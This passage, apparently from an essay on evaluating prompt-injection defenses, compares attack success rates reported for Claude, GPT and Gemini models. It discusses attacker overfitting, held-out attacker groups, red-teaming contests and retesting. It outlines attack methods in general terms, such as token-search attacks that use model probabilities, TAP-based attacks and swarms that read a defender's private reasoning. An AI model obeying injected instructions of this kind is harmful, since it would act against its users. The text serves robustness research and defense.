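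The choice of scenario mattered more than the choice of defender. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall attack success rates, at 8.3% and 11.1%. But in one scenario, attacks on Claude succeeded in 60% of runs, compared with 7% for both GPT-5.4 and the Gemini model. The released transcripts work out to 15 runs per defender in each scenario, so attacks succeeded nine times against Claude and once against each of the others. Across all the scenarios, agreement about which defender was strongest was only 0.21 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). With so few runs, chance must have changed some of the rankings, but the average result would still be a poor guide to any particular new scenario.

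A single attacking model also missed much of what the others found. Together, the three found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. The maximum possible is three times, so the attackers overlapped little in that case, although the pool also had three times as many runs.

### What developers report now

OpenAI mostly reports attack success rates per attempt. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that in October GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. Indirect injections therefore succeeded 2.87% of the time, compared with 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol in August. That would be a modest improvement if OpenAI used the same attacker and scenarios both times. Otherwise, the figures aren't comparable.

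OpenAI ran the GPT-5.6 test itself, using GPT-Red, which had also supplied training attacks. TechRepublic points out that the percentages measure how often attempts succeeded in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product. An average success rate of 2.87% also doesn't show whether the successes were spread evenly over the scenarios or concentrated in a few that break almost every time.

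Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 separates results by setting, number of attempts and safeguards, according to VentureBeat. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, attacks succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, so the test may have covered only 14 scenarios, with attacks succeeding in three fewer when safeguards were on.

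Later Claude models were much better at resisting a single attack attempt. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an outside summary of Anthropic's results, gives a single-attempt success rate for computer use of 0.43% for Claude Mythos Preview, down from 17.8% for Opus 4.6. In a web browser without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 1 of 148 cases, compared with about 80% for Opus 4.6. But a rate of 0.43% would still mean a 58% chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts. Uneven difficulty would probably make the real figure lower, though measuring by how much would require a test with 200 attempts.

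Small percentages are also easy to misread. Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on coding agents had success rates of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. Fable 5 is extremely robust if 0.41% is the share of scenarios broken, but if it is the share of attempts that succeeded, up to 56% of scenarios could have broken. Opus 4.8 also looks worse than the older Opus 4.6, which had a 0% rate in coding. Opus 4.8 may be more vulnerable, or Anthropic may have used a stronger attacker or harder scenarios.

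In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on an external prompt-injection benchmark run by Gray Swan. On Anthropic's own coding and computer-use tests, the same model ranked between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, so the ranking of Anthropic's models depends on the test.

An outside benchmark might not use held-out attackers. After the Arena contest, Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating company the attacks on its own models to help make those models more robust. If a company trains on those attacks, the next Gray Swan test may include new texts from people whose methods were already covered in training.

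Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes attack programs with different levels of access to the model. One adds random tokens to an attack and keeps those that make the desired output more probable, so it needs access to the model's probabilities. Another, based on TAP, uses only the model's text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google uses the results of such tests to make Gemini more resilient. The attackers are adaptive, but after a few rounds they are no longer held out, because Gemini has been changed in response to them.

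Kurakin and colleagues' results for Gemini 4 Argon are easier to interpret because the researchers give the share of scenarios broken at two budgets and name the attacker. But they work at Google DeepMind and were testing Google's own model. The model's outside safeguards were also switched off, so the results describe the model, not the product customers use.

A customer therefore can't rank the three companies from these figures. Rates of 2.87% of attempts for GPT-6 Sol and 34% of scenarios for Gemini 4 Argon don't show that OpenAI's model is safer. To compare them, someone would have to run the same attacker against both models, with the same scenarios and budget.

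### Leaving out whole groups of attackers

A developer could get closer to measuring the effect of unfamiliar attackers by holding out an entire group of attackers. Suppose the developer has attacks from contest entrants, paid experts, search programs and attackers trained with reinforcement learning. They would tune the defense on three groups, let the fourth attack it live, and repeat until each group had been held out once. With the undefended model as a baseline, the four-number comparison would give an overfitting gap for every group.

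This method would show whether protection depends on having seen a particular kind of attacker. Retraining a large model four times would be expensive, so the method suits filters and small models better. Jain and colleagues' transcripts could support a small version with three attacking models, but those models all worked the same way, so they differ less from each other than people differ from programs.

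There is also a limit to what a few groups can show about the next one. If four tested groups and one new group were all random draws from the same pool of possible attackers, each would be equally likely to have the highest success rate. The new group would therefore do better than all four tested groups with a probability of 1/5. For *n* tested groups, the probability is

1 / (*n* + 1)

and reducing it to 5% takes 19 groups. Even this is optimistic, because real attackers aren't random draws. The ones who attack a particular product are more likely to be those who expect to succeed.

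### New scenarios, informed outsiders and later tests

Recurring contests change the scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues plan quarterly updates with new scenarios and current models, and want to test models with and without reasoning. In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform with a competition whose $300,000 prize pool was more than seven times that of the earlier one. Kahn reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it and that new scenarios were to appear every week until November 2.

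If a model resisted attacks in old scenarios but not in new ones, the contest would show that its developer had fitted it to the old tasks. It would show less about new attackers, because many of the same people probably return. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that the community of about 15,000 would be shrinking without the company's efforts to keep people engaged. The new platform's beginner challenges could help attract people with different habits.

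Comparing one contest with the next is also difficult when the scenarios, models and entrants all change. Organizers could include the same old model in every contest as a reference. If attacks on it succeeded twice as often as in the previous contest, the scenarios must have become easier or the entrants better, so a similar rise on a newer model would not mean that the newer model was worse.

The public contest tests models with their guardrails on, so it can't show how much of the protection comes from the model itself. Gray Swan sometimes tests models without guardrails in private contests, but those participants are vetted and sign nondisclosure agreements.

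Outside attackers with full knowledge of a defense would come closer to the worst case. They have less reason than its designers to stop after a failed attack, and their knowledge removes any protection that depends on secrecy. Kurakin and colleagues tested the effect of one kind of knowledge by letting a swarm running on Gemini 3.8 Flash read the defending model's private reasoning. Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 100% of scenarios when its reasoning was hidden and 92% when the swarm could read it. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share fell from 73% to 61%.

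A test that uses only informed attackers exaggerates the danger from attackers who don't know about the defense. MELON stopped most attacks by people who didn't know about it, and such a test wouldn't show that benefit. A developer needs to test with both kinds of attacker to find out how much of the protection depends on secrecy.

Outside testers can have interests of their own. In *FrontierBreach*, PromptArmor, a security company that shares its name with the filter tested in *PIArena*, describes its benchmark as the only known one with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has a commercial reason to find weaknesses. This matters less when a tester reports a successful attack than when it reports a failed one, because Google can rerun a successful attack, but nobody can easily check how hard a tester tried before giving up.

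Retesting after release is the only remedy that can include attackers who didn't exist when the developer finished the defense. Shi and colleagues describe a set of adaptive attacks that Google runs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. Gavish adds that Google looks for new attacks through internal and external programs. Testing each new attacker against both old and new models would show whether a defense is weakening with age or newer models are harder to break.

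Outsiders have more trouble doing this. Rando and colleagues point out that companies often update closed models without announcing it, so a second test may not be on the same model. If an attack stops working, the company may have made the model more robust in general or just blocked that one text. A fixed version number would help outsiders repeat the old test, and a new adaptive attack would help them tell which happened.

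### Repeating a result without releasing the attacker

Retesting also requires the same attacker to still be available, but developers seldom release strong attackers, and the public toolkit that Kurakin and colleagues tried was too weak to replace them. Kurakin and colleagues published a detailed description of their own swarm, but its strongest version runs on Gemini 4 Argon with the safety classifiers off, so an outsider who rebuilt it with the public version of the model might get a weaker attacker.

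Jain and colleagues released their scenarios, attack software and transcripts. Their attackers are general-purpose models that other researchers can use, so the test is much easier to repeat, at least until the companies change or retire those models. Dziemian and colleagues released their test environment and 95 attacks on a Qwen model, none of which had worked on any closed model. They withheld most of the attack texts but offer to run the full set on request. This lets outsiders check the scoring without giving criminals attacks that work on the most widely used products.

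A government institute could do the same with complete attackers. The U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute already have the full contest data. If they also held the strongest attack programs, they could run them against each new model and publish the success rate at several budgets. They would have to withhold the successful texts from developers for a while, or at least replace the attackers regularly, because a model trained on those texts would no longer be facing unfamiliar attackers. But withholding the texts would delay repairs to products already in use.
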